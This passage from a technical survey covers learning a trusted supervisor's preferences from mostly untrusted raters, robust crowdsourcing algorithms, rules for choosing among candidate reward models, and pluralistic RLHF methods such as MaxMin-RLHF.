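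However, the agent becomes independent slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 100,000 questions for $n = 1$ and about 720,000 for $n = 10$. A list of 20 candidates that includes an exactly right one needs at most 19 questions, however many rounds there are. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects and proved that the agent can earn high reward there while asking less and less often.

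### Where verified judgments come from

Every method in this section needs someone whose answers are known to be genuine, but the list exists because nobody could tell which raters were genuine. This looks circular. A designer who could identify the genuine supervisor also seems to have no need for the untrusted raters.

The second half of this objection overlooks the time needed to collect and check judgments. A hospital may know which five doctors should decide how its system answers patients. Those doctors can spare an afternoon for a few dozen comparisons, but they can't supply the 41 million judgments that 41,000 raters make when each answers a thousand questions. Checking those judgments at one minute each would take about 340 years of full-time work. Authenticating 19 judgments is easy by comparison, because the designer can ask the doctors in person, give them time to think, and record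 their answers. Charikar and colleagues similarly note that a small, carefully checked set of crowdsourced data is often available even when most of the data is unreliable.

The first half of the objection is correct when the designer does not know who the supervisor is. In the symmetry argument, verified judgments help because they come from a supporter of $r_A$ in one situation and a supporter of $r_B$ in the other. Checking only the content of the judgments would lead the designer to accept both, so the designer needs outside evidence, such as a signed contract or personal acquaintance. Without any verified judgments, the symmetry remains. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is safe enough for it.

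Between these extremes, the designer may have judgments that are probably genuine. If each one has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the contests of 43 questions already allow for those errors. If there is a 5% chance that an impostor has taken over the supervisor's account, all the answers may be false together, and asking more questions through that account doesn't reduce the 5%. Using five separate channels, each with an independent 5% chance of capture, would reduce the chance that impostors control a majority to about 0.1%, but would require five times as many questions.

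Because the choice depends on so few judgments, attackers also have more reason to target them. Lee and colleagues warn that adversarial examples could steer their system towards harmful preferences, and they recommend logging and auditing the examples. The list offers some protection, because an impostor who supplies all the verified judgments can still only choose among the candidates already on it. To promote their own value model, the impostor would also need enough raters to get it onto the list. The impostor could influence the result much more freely if a model were fitted directly to the verified judgments.

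When several principals, such as doctors and patients, share the system, a doctor's verified judgments can identify the doctors' candidate but are not evidence against the patients' candidate, which was never meant to match them. The designer would need verified judgments from each principal to match each group with its candidate, and would still have to decide what the system should do when the candidates conflict.

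## Three schemes that combine many unknown raters with one trusted judge

A few verified judgments can decide among the candidates on a finished list. Three published schemes start before there is a list. They have a pool of unknown raters, each of whom has judged only a small part of the material, and use one trusted judge to get a single answer from the pool. The judge is the genuine supervisor or a delegate, so each of the judge's ratings is a verified judgment. Steinhardt and colleagues pick the best items in a large collection. Michela Meister and Gregory Valiant, in *A Data Prism*, recover one group's yes-or-no opinions of a fixed set of items. Zeng and Shen learn a rule that also applies to items nobody has rated. Below, $m$ is the number of items and $n$ is the number of raters.

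### Finding the best items in a sparse table of ratings

Suppose a developer has a million candidate answers and wants to train on the best tenth. Each rater scores $k$ randomly assigned answers from 0 to 1, so most of the rater-answer table stays blank. At least $\alpha n$ of the $n$ raters are genuine, meaning that their scores match the judge's on average and their errors are independent. The others may do anything.

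Theorem 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues covers the case with as many raters as items. Let $\beta$ be the share of items to select and $k_0$ the number of items the judge rates. If

$$k \ge \frac{C_1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k_0 \ge \frac{C_2\log\frac{1}{\alpha\beta\varepsilon}}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

for certain constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, then with 99% probability the algorithm selects items whose average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best possible selection.

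In the paper's example, the task is to find the best three of six items whose quality, by the judge's standard, is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Rater | The rater's top three | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1st, 2nd and 3rd best | 0.80 |
| Adversary | 1st, 2nd and 6th best | 0.63 |
| Random | 1st, 3rd and 5th best | 0.60 |

The adversary agrees with the genuine raters about the two best items but puts the worst item in its top three. If the algorithm knew every rater's full top three, it could use a few of the judge's ratings to tell which raters to trust. But it has only a few scores from each rater, and two raters who each score 300 of a million items usually have no scored items in common, so it cannot group raters by comparing them in pairs.

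Instead, the algorithm fits a matrix $M$ to the whole table. The entry $M_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, and a 1 means that item $j$ belongs in rater $i$'s top share $\beta$. With $\tilde A_{ij}$ as the rater's score, or 0 for a blank, the algorithm solves

$$\max_M \sum_{i,j} \tilde A_{ij} M_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le M_{ij} \le 1,\quad \sum_j M_{ij} \le \beta m,\quad \|M\|_* \le \frac{2}{\alpha\varepsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta n m}$$

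The sum favors items that the rater scored highly but doesn't determine how to fill in the blanks. The cap on $\|M\|_*$, the nuclear norm, fills them in by limiting how much raters' selections can differ. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the matrix. It stands in for the rank, which counts the patterns but is hard to optimize.

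If 100 raters select the same 100 items, their rows have a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{100 \times 100} = 100$. If each rater selects 100 items that no other rater selects, each row contributes $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and the total is 1,000. Under a cap on the nuclear norm, the algorithm does best by giving the same selection to many raters whose scores are compatible.

The genuine raters' shared selection has a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}$. The cap has to be at least $1/\alpha$ times larger, because the adversary can fill the pool with forged blocs that each have their own selection. All the other constraints apply to one row at a time, so the cap is the only way a forged row can affect a genuine one. Steinhardt and colleagues add a further factor of $2/\varepsilon$ to limit this influence, but they don't know whether it is necessary.

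The judge rates $k_0$ random items after the raters have finished, so no rater can tailor answers to the items the judge rates. For each row, the algorithm adds up the judge's ratings of the items selected in that row. It keeps the $\alpha n$ rows with the highest totals and averages them. Some of these rows may belong to dishonest raters, but this does no harm if their selections are as good as those of honest raters. The average gives each item a fraction, which the algorithm rounds at random to yes or no. If a second set of the judge's ratings shows that the rounding lost too much quality, the algorithm rounds again.

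Only these last steps depend on the judge. If several principals share a system and each has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters, each principal can rate its own $k_0$ items and pick its own rows from the same fitted matrix.

### Why the workload does not grow, and why it is still too large

As in an opinion poll, estimating the average quality of a selection to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ ratings of items in it, however many items it contains. Only a share $\beta$ of randomly chosen items falls inside any selection, so the judge must rate $1/\beta$ times as many. The estimates have to hold only for groups of $\alpha n$ rows, not for each row, so the logarithm contains $1/\alpha$ but not $n$. When $\alpha \le \beta$, any method needs at least about $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$ ratings from the judge.

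Each rater's workload stays constant as the collection grows because more raters share the work. With as many raters as items, every item receives $k$ scores on average, $\alpha k$ of them genuine. If items outnumber raters, each rater's workload rises in proportion to $m/n$. One reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper found the constant workload unsurprising, since the theorem tolerates a constant share of error.

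However, the constant workload is very large. For $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formulas give about 230,000 scores per rater and 1,300 from the judge, even if $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1. Another reviewer called the raters' workload impractical even when $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are all one half, which gives 256 scores per rater.

The figure of 230,000 may be partly an artifact of the proof, in which the number of scores grows with the square of the cap. The extra $2/\varepsilon$ in the cap therefore accounts for two of the four factors of $1/\varepsilon$. If it were unnecessary, 230,000 would fall to about 9,000. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the best possible figure might be of order $\log(1/\alpha)/(\min(\alpha,\beta)\,\varepsilon^2)$, which is about 300 here, but nobody has proved this for their setting.

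A more general theorem allows genuine raters to be harsher or more lenient than the judge if they rank the items in roughly the same order. Suppose every item is either good or bad and a genuine rater agrees with the judge 60% of the time. The gap between that rater's average scores for good and bad items is then a fifth of its true size, and the bound on the lost quality rises from $2\varepsilon$ to $6\varepsilon$. To restore the original bound, the designer would have to cut $\varepsilon$ to a third of its value, which multiplies each rater's work by 81.

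Reviewers also asked how the judge's ratings differ from a "gold set", the questions with known answers that many crowdsourcing projects use to test workers. The two provide similar information, but a gold set requires every worker to answer test questions. Here a rater doesn't need to have scored any of the items the judge scored, because the fitted matrix connects the rater's scores to the judge's.

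### The limit on each row

The constraint $\sum_j M_{ij} \le \beta m$ allows every rater the same number of selections. Without it, a spammer could gain influence by praising far more items than honest raters do.

Suppose 10,000 raters each score all 10,000 items, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. A simpler scheme might drop the row limit and subtract one half from every score, so that selecting an item scored 1 gains 0.5 and selecting one scored 0 loses 0.5. The table compares the genuine raters with a bloc of spammers who all give top marks to the same random half of the items.

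| Bloc | Raters | Items praised | Total gain | Nuclear norm | Gain per unit of norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Spammers | 300 | 5,000 | 750,000 | 1,225 | 612 |

An algorithm that limited only the nuclear norm would include a bloc of spammers first, even though the genuine raters outnumber that bloc by more than three to one. The 9,000 dishonest raters could form 30 such blocs. To leave room for the genuine selection, the designer would have to raise the nuclear norm limit by a factor of up to $1/\beta$, here ten, and the proof would then require up to 100 times as many scores per rater. With the row limit, a spammer who praises half the collection gets no extra selections.

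### Recovering one group's opinions from a mixed survey

Meister and Valiant's scheme needs far fewer answers from each rater. In their example, a company has surveyed customers about its products without recording which customers are students. Each customer judged $r$ products, and the company now wants the students' opinions of all $m$ products. It hires some students to judge a random sample of products, and these students serve as the trusted judge.

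Let $p$ be the probability that a genuine rater, here a student, gets any one item wrong. The algorithm recovers all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the opinions, whatever the other raters do, if

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

With ten error-free answers from each rater, $\alpha$ only has to exceed 1/1,024. If genuine raters get 10% of their answers wrong, the threshold rises to about 1/357, and at 30% it is about 1/29.

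The method turns the survey into a constraint-satisfaction problem, in which rules forbid some combinations of values for each small group of unknowns. Any $r$ items have $2^r$ possible combinations of yes and no. A genuine rater reports the correct combination with probability at least $(1-p)^r$, so at least a share $\alpha(1-p)^r$ of the raters who judged those items report it. When $\alpha$ is above the threshold, this share is more than $1/2^r$. The algorithm can therefore forbid every combination reported by a share of $1/2^r$ or less without forbidding the correct one. This always forbids at least one combination, because the shares add up to 1 and so cannot all exceed $1/2^r$.

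The table shows this for two items and 100 error-free raters. The other raters are hiding the truth as well as they can.

| Answers on items A and B | 30 genuine raters | 25 genuine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no (correct) | 30 | 25 |
| Yes, yes | 35 | 25 |
| No, no | 35 | 25 |
| No, yes | 0 | 25 |

With 30 genuine raters, the algorithm rules out "no, yes". If only 25 are genuine, the others can make all four combinations equally common for every pair of items at once, so the dataset contains no information about the truth. The same construction works for any $r$ and $p$ when $\alpha$ equals the threshold, so no algorithm can do better. For $r = 1$ and error-free answers, the threshold is one half, which matches the earlier finding that anonymous single choices can contain no information about a minority.

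Forbidding "no, yes" means that if A is no, B must also be no. Every pair of items has such a rule, so for any item A, at least one of its two values forces the values of at least half the other items. The paper calls this A's optimistic value and the other its pessimistic value.

The algorithm guesses that every item has its pessimistic value and asks the judge about a random sample. It accepts the guesses if 90 answers all match, because the chance of that would be less than 1% if more than 5% of the guesses were wrong. If an answer contradicts the guess, that item has its optimistic value, which settles at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats the process on the remaining items.

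For larger $r$, the scheme first converts rules about $r$ items into provisional rules about $r-1$ items, then repeats this down to single items. If the judge's answers contradict a provisional rule, it works back up through larger groups until it finds a combination that settles at least $1/2^r$ of the remaining items.

In effect, the rules define a list and the judge picks from it. Meister and Valiant show that every solution that breaks no rule is close to one of a limited number of candidates. For $r = 2$ and a tolerance of 5%, about 96,000 candidates are enough, however many items there are. Perfect accuracy is impractical, though, because the rules may forbid only the combination in which all $r$ answers are no. Any solution with fewer than $r$ noes is then possible, and the judge would have to check nearly every item to find the noes.

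### The price in raters

The number of answers the judge must give grows quickly with $r$ but does not depend on $m$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is $4^r\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 1,500 answers when $r = 2$ and 97 million when $r = 10$. A slower method that searches the candidates directly needs only about 200 answers when $r = 2$ and 700 when $r = 10$, but its running time grows at least as fast as $m^r$.

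The number of raters is a bigger obstacle. Enough raters must judge all the items in each group of $r$ for the correct combination to stand out, which takes about $m^r$ raters. The 2018 published version reduces the exponent to the smallest $r$ that the threshold allows. For 10,000 products and error-free genuine raters, that is about 100 million raters if $\alpha = 0.3$ and $10^{16}$ if $\alpha = 0.1$.

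A number of raters nearly proportional to $m$ is enough if the designer can assign the items and the other raters don't adapt their answers to the choice of groups. The algorithm uses only a small selection of groups, so it doesn't need answers about the rest. The assumption that the other raters don't adapt is plausible for a survey in which they are customers with different tastes, or for a system shared by several principals. It is hard to justify if they are impostors who can see what the designer asks.

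Meister and Valiant argue that fitting a low-rank matrix, as in the scheme for selecting the best items, could not work with so few answers. A table with $r$ entries in each row always fits some matrix of rank $r$ exactly, so at best the fit can distinguish about $r$ groups. $\alpha$ would then have to be at least about $1/r$, compared with $1/2^r$ for their own method. However, their method needs a huge number of raters.

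A designer could apply the scheme to preferences by treating each pair of answers as an item and asking whether the first is better. But a thousand answers make nearly 500,000 pairs, and the theorem does not use the fact that a person who prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C.

### Trusting strong agreement and asking about the rest

Zeng and Shen cite a finding that more than 60% of people confidently give the wrong answer when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If only 30% of raters are genuine, a 60% majority is weak evidence, because it might not include any of them. But if genuine raters never err, an answer given by more than 70% of raters must be right, because at least one of those raters must be genuine.

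Awasthi and colleagues built a scheme on this reasoning for error-free genuine raters. When agreement on an item is strong enough, the algorithm accepts the majority's answer. Otherwise it asks the judge and drops every rater who got the item wrong. With 100 genuine raters among 1,000, if at most 90% agree on an item, at least 100 raters are wrong, and all of them are impostors. Nine such items would remove all 900 impostors. The algorithm estimates agreement from samples, so the theorem allows up to $2/\alpha$ questions to the judge, or 20 in this case. For $\alpha = 0.4$, one question is enough.

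The judge's reply exposes impostors who give enough wrong answers to create doubt, while those who answer correctly to stay in the pool do no harm.

Zeng and Shen allow genuine raters to err on any item with probability at most $\eta$. The share of wrong answers is then at most $1-(1-\eta)\alpha$ on average, so an answer shared by more raters than that can be trusted. To account for sampling error, the algorithm skips the judge only when agreement is at least $1-(1-\eta)\alpha/4$, which is about 95% for $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.01$.

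The judge's reply now also removes some genuine raters. After each reply, the genuine fraction changes from $\alpha$ to at least

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\alpha}{1-\frac{(1-\eta)\,\alpha}{8}}$$

The numerator accounts for the genuine raters who made a mistake, and the denominator accounts for the whole pool getting smaller. For $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the first reply raises the guaranteed fraction only to 20.3%. By this formula, the fraction reaches 70% after at most 40 replies, and the algorithm then relies on ordinary majority votes.

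With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the same formula gives 9.9%, so each reply could make the pool worse. To rule this out, the theorem requires $\eta < \alpha/16$.

### From labels to a rule

The algorithm uses the trustworthy labels to learn a rule that sorts items into two classes. It fits one rule to a modest number of labelled items, then a second to a mixture in which half the items are ones the first rule got wrong. It fits a third to items on which the first two disagree, and the final rule is the majority vote of all three. If each rule is wrong on 10% of the kind of items it was fitted to, the combined rule is wrong on at most 2.8% of ordinary items. The algorithm needs fewer carefully checked labels because each of the three rules can be rough.

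The guarantee covers new items from the same source and, unlike the results on regression, requires no assumption about how the features are distributed. The designer chooses the items and can show the same one to many raters, so an adversary can corrupt only the answers. But the theorem does assume that some candidate rule matches the judge perfectly.

The scheme could be applied to value models, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Each item would be a pair of answers, described by the difference between their features, and its label would be the better answer. The scheme can then learn a value model that is a weighted sum of features. For 4,096 features, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.01$ and an error of 5%, it needs about 8 million judgments from raters, ignoring constants and logarithms.

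The noise condition is the main difficulty. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a genuine rater's chance of picking the worse answer must be at most about 0.6% for every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this requires the two answers' scores to differ by more than 5. The designer could ask only about pairs with an obvious winner, but the guarantee would then cover only such pairs.

Zeng and Shen also give a version that uses comparisons but still learns a rule with two classes, such as whether a patient needs intensive care. Deciding that may take a specialist, but less experienced doctors can often say which of two patients is sicker. The algorithm sorts the patients by these comparisons, then finds the point where the label changes by repeatedly halving the range. For 1,000 patients, the crowd labels only about ten.

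The sorting and the labelling both use the agreement test, and the judge settles doubtful comparisons and labels. The error rate $\eta$ must be below a sixteenth of the genuine fraction, both among those who label and among those who compare. The total number of questions does not fall, because the comparisons replace the labels.

### Theorems without experiments

None of the three papers reports an experiment, and nobody seems to have implemented or tested the schemes since. Two reviewers of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues asked for a real-world test. A third doubted that online reviews were a suitable application, because tastes differ and an expert's rating would have no special authority. This objection is weaker for value learning, where the goal is to learn the judge's own preferences.

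Researchers have gone further with methods that use no judge, but these need most raters to be genuine. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) tested such a method on real and synthetic data with corrupted workers. The method assumes that most workers answer each question correctly with some fixed probability, while the rest may do anything. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which learns rewards from a crowd's comparisons, weights users by how their answers vary together. It treats people who consistently differ from the majority as a minority "cartel", so it would treat the genuine raters that way if they were the minority.

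The table compares the three schemes, omitting constants for all three and logarithmic factors for the last two. In the last row, $d$ is the number of features, and $T$ is about $1/\alpha$ when genuine raters rarely err.

| Scheme | Assumption about genuine raters | Judgments from raters | Judgments from the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | A share $\alpha$ ranks items roughly as the judge does, with independent errors | $1/(\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4)$ each, with as many raters as items | $\log(1/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon))/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$ | The best share $\beta$ of a fixed set of items |
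| *A Data Prism* | A share above $1/(2-2p)^r$ errs independently with probability at most $p$ | $r$ each from $m^r$ raters, or from about $m$ if the others do not adapt | $4^r\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ | Yes-or-no ratings of a fixed set of items |
| Zeng and Shen | A share $\alpha$ errs with probability at most $\eta < \alpha/16$ on every item | $dT/(\varepsilon\alpha^2)$ in total | $T$ | A rule for new items |

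## Choosing among candidates when nobody can be asked

Deferral works only if the supervisor can be reached and the decision can wait. Otherwise, the system has to act on the candidate models it already has. It can average their scores, choose the option with the best worst case or the one whose largest regret is smallest, or pick a candidate at random and follow it. If each decision affects only one user, it can also give each user a separate model.

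### Four options and a planted candidate

Suppose the list contains candidates A and B, one of which is correct, and a third that an adversary planted. The system must take one of three actions or do nothing. An option's regret under a candidate is the gap between the score the candidate gives it and the highest score the candidate gives any option.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Do nothing |
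|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Planted candidate | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| *Average score* | −30 | −30 | −29.3 | 0 |
| *Worst score* | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| *Largest regret* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

All three rules select doing nothing, although both A and B give option 3 a score of 6. The planted candidate determines the outcome only because its numbers are bigger. An obvious remedy is to rescale each candidate's scores to run from 0 to 1.

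| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Planted candidate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Average score* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| *Worst score* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging now selects option 3. The worst-case rule gives a four-way tie, and so does the regret rule, because an option's regret is now 1 minus its score.

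The planted candidate has more power under the worst-case rule than the tie suggests. For example, A and B might both score a new option, option 4, at 0.5 out of 10, or 0.05 after rescaling. If the planted candidate gives option 4 the top score and everything else the bottom score, option 4 has a worst score of 0.05 and every other option has a worst score of 0. The system then chooses option 4, even though A and B both rate it nearly worthless. One planted candidate can force the choice of any option this way, as long as every other candidate scores that option above its own lowest score. Averaging resists this attack, because option 3 still averages 0.40 and option 4 averages only 0.37.

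But averaging fails when many of the candidates are planted. If the adversary adds a second copy of the planted candidate from the first example, option 3's average falls to 0.3, below the 0.5 for doing nothing. Copies don't affect the worst-case and regret rules, because repeating a candidate doesn't change any option's minimum score or maximum regret. When genuine raters are a small minority, most of the list may be planted, and the average then mostly reflects what the adversary wants. Merging near-duplicates helps against copies but not against planted candidates that differ from one another.

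### What a veto is good for

Letting any candidate veto an action also gives the worst-case rule its main advantage. If the supervisor's exact value model is on the list, the selected option's true score is at least as high as its worst score on the list. So if every candidate scores doing nothing at 0, the system never takes an action that the supervisor would rate below doing nothing. Planted candidates can't make it do harm, though they can still make it useless. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent similarly gives up some usefulness for safety.

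To get this protection, the designer should shift each candidate's scores so that doing nothing gets exactly 0. This doesn't change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions, which depend only on differences in score. Without the shift, a planted candidate could make the system act by scoring doing nothing at −200 and the other options at −100. Doing nothing must also actually be safe. A veto does little harm when it leaves a gardening question unanswered, but it may be fatal when it stops a patient from getting emergency treatment.

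Designers often use pessimism in settings without an adversary. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) splits one preference dataset into equal parts, trains a language model on each, and combines the models pessimistically. All of those models estimate the same thing, so a low score from one is a reason to doubt higher scores from the others. But when the candidate models are built from mostly untrusted data, a low score may only show that an adversary dislikes the answer.

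### Where the scale comes from

In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a score gap reflects how consistently raters choose, which need not match how much the choice matters to them. Human raters might produce a gap of 2, while bots that pick the better answer 9,999 times in 10,000 produce a gap of 9.2. If the bots always pick the better answer, the gap in an unpenalized fit grows without limit. An adversary can therefore inflate a forged candidate's scores just by answering consistently.

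Rescaling removes this advantage but also discards real differences in intensity, so a candidate that scores the options almost equally counts as much as one that scores them far apart. The result also depends on which options are available. Suppose the system gains an option 5 that A scores at −90, B at 0 and the planted candidate at −100. No rule would choose option 5, but it widens A's range from 10 points to 100, so A's rescaled scores for the original options all fall between 0.9 and 1. The average for option 3 rises to 0.52, but option 2 and doing nothing overtake it, both at 0.63. Anyone who can add options can therefore influence the choice without changing the existing ratings.

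### Drawing a candidate by lot

A fair lottery does not require the candidates' scores to be on a common scale. The system draws one of the $m$ candidates at random and takes the option that candidate ranks highest. In the example, it takes option 1, option 2 or no action, each with probability 1/3. Each candidate's top option is chosen a third of the time, and rescaled scores are never negative, so the average rescaled score under each candidate is at least a third of that candidate's maximum. With $m$ candidates, the guaranteed fraction is $1/m$, however the planted candidates score the options.

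No rule can guarantee all $m$ candidates an expected score above $1/m$. If each candidate gives a different option a score of 1 and everything else 0, the probabilities of choosing those options add up to at most 1, so at least one candidate's expected score is no more than $1/m$.

In some cases the system can do better than the fair draw by choosing the probabilities that maximize the lowest expected rescaled score among the candidates. Here it would take option 3 with probability 62.5% and do nothing otherwise, which gives every candidate an expected score of 0.375. The lowest expected score is never below $1/m$, because the fair draw is one of the lotteries the system can choose. However, the choice of lottery still depends on the menu, because the rescaled scores do.

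The fair draw's weakness is that it gives the planted candidate complete control a third of the time. That candidate's favorite in the table is harmless, but an adversary could plant a candidate whose favorite is to send every patient's records to a stranger. The supervisor might accept losing a third of the decisions if there are thousands of them and each is small and reversible. For one irreversible decision, a one-in-three chance of disaster is far worse than the inaction that the worst-case rule would produce. The system could first discard every option that any candidate scores below doing nothing, but the planted candidate could then veto any option again by giving it a low enough score.

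Lotteries also matter in voting theory. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that are strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. It relies on a classic theorem that any strategyproof voting rule involving chance must be a random mixture of dictatorships, which always follow the same voter, and rules that only ever choose between the same two options. The fair draw fits this description because it is a random mixture of dictatorships.

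The fair draw can lose most of the achievable value. Suppose 20 raters each have a favorite that is worthless to everyone else, and all of them rate the same compromise almost as highly as their favorite. The compromise is worth nearly 20 in total, but the fair draw never chooses it and always picks a favorite worth about 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, in the worst case, no strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves more than $1/k$ of the best possible total.

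### When every candidate is legitimate

If the candidates belong to different principals, none of them was planted, and the same rules become ways of sharing control. A veto can protect a minority. Ordinary training with one pooled reward model also shares control, because a loss function acts as an implicit aggregation rule, as An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

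According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a single language model serves a mixed population best if it maximizes the average reward across types of user. Anonymous choices are not enough to learn that average, but the paper shows that pairs of judgments from the same person allow an approximate correction. Maximizing the average can still leave a small group very badly off if everyone else gains a little.

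*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-case rule to groups of people instead. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model with a reward model. The paper first shows what goes wrong with a single reward model.

If each group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the raters and chooses according to its own preference probabilities $p_u$, the pooled choices follow the weighted average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. A single reward model fitted to these choices reproduces that average as closely as it can, so it may not match any group's preferences.

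The result measures how far apart two groups are by the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they never do. With two groups, let $\tau$ be this distance. With more, $\tau$ is how much farther group $u$ is from some chosen comparison group than any other group is, and the result applies only if this is positive. If $\phi^*$ are the weights of the pooled model, $\phi_u^*$ are those of group $u$, and $D$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, then

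$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ \ge\ \frac{\tau\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

For two groups with $\tau = 0.8$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the bound is $0.02/D$ for the majority and $0.18/D$ for the minority, nine times as large. A second theorem extends this result to the language model. Training against the pooled reward model serves group $u$ less well than training against the group's own reward model would, and the lower bound on this shortfall also grows with $\tau(1-\eta(u))$.

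A single function can't represent two groups that disagree, though separate functions may represent both. Unlike the symmetry argument, this result doesn't concern which group is genuine.

**Fitting the mixture.** The algorithm fits a separate reward model for each group without knowing who belongs to which. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between two steps:

- It assigns each rater to the reward model that makes all of that rater's choices most probable.
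- It refits each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it.

It repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. This works only if the data show which judgments came from the same rater. The designer also has to set the number of groups.

**The objective.** Write $\pi$ for the language model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started from and $r_u$ for group $u$'s reward model. The algorithm looks for

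$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and makes one training update for that group.

In a small test, GPT-2 completed film reviews for an 80% majority who wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority who wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward made the reviews positive but too long for the minority. Training with MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short.

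The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated raters from three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. The fitting method put every rater in the right group after four rounds. The researchers also fitted a single reward model to one pair of groups, varying the groups' sizes. With equal groups, the reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At two to one, its accuracy on the minority was 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

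The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging according to each group's preferences, favored the trained model over the original Tulu2-7B. In the ten-to-one row, group B is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
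| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The gain over the ten-to-one row is large for every minority. The middle row is the fairer comparison, though, because the mixture was fitted to evenly split groups, and group B gains 2 to 8 points over that row. Each test used only 50 prompts, so chance alone could easily move a figure by 7 points. The results are clear evidence that a pooled reward model fails minorities, but weaker evidence that the max-min objective is the best solution.

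The objective would be dangerous if one of the groups were forged, because each update targets the group with the lowest reward. A forged group with demands that no answer can satisfy would always have the lowest reward and receive every update, so the planted veto would act throughout the training run.

### What later work changed

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups did about equally well only when the minority was at least about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's data, so a small group gets an inaccurate model, and optimizing for that model does little to protect the group.

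Their alternative learns a common set of traits from everyone's data, and learns each group's weights on those traits from that group's data alone. In another version of the film-review task, with a minority of 1%, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 when training on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, sharing traits helped when the minority was 10% or less but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. Unlike fitting each group separately, sharing traits also lets forged raters affect every group's model, because their data helps determine the common traits.

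The max-min objective compares absolute rewards, so it can give too much weight to a group that would never score highly. Suppose one group could get as much as 10 and another at most 2. One answer gives them 9 and 1, and a second gives them 2 each. Max-min chooses the second, although the first group loses 7 points and the other gains only 1. The regret rule chooses the first answer, which leaves each group 1 point short of its best.

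*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies this rule to training language models. Its version of expectation-maximization gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group instead of a fixed assignment. The method trains one language model per group, then a single model for everyone, giving more weight after each round to the groups with the most regret. The test used simulated raters who answered opinion polls as people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan do. With the single model, the largest regret of any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training on the pooled data and 3.54 for a lottery that sampled uniformly from the groups' models. The lottery limits what an adversary can do, but it had the worst result in this test, where every group was sincere.

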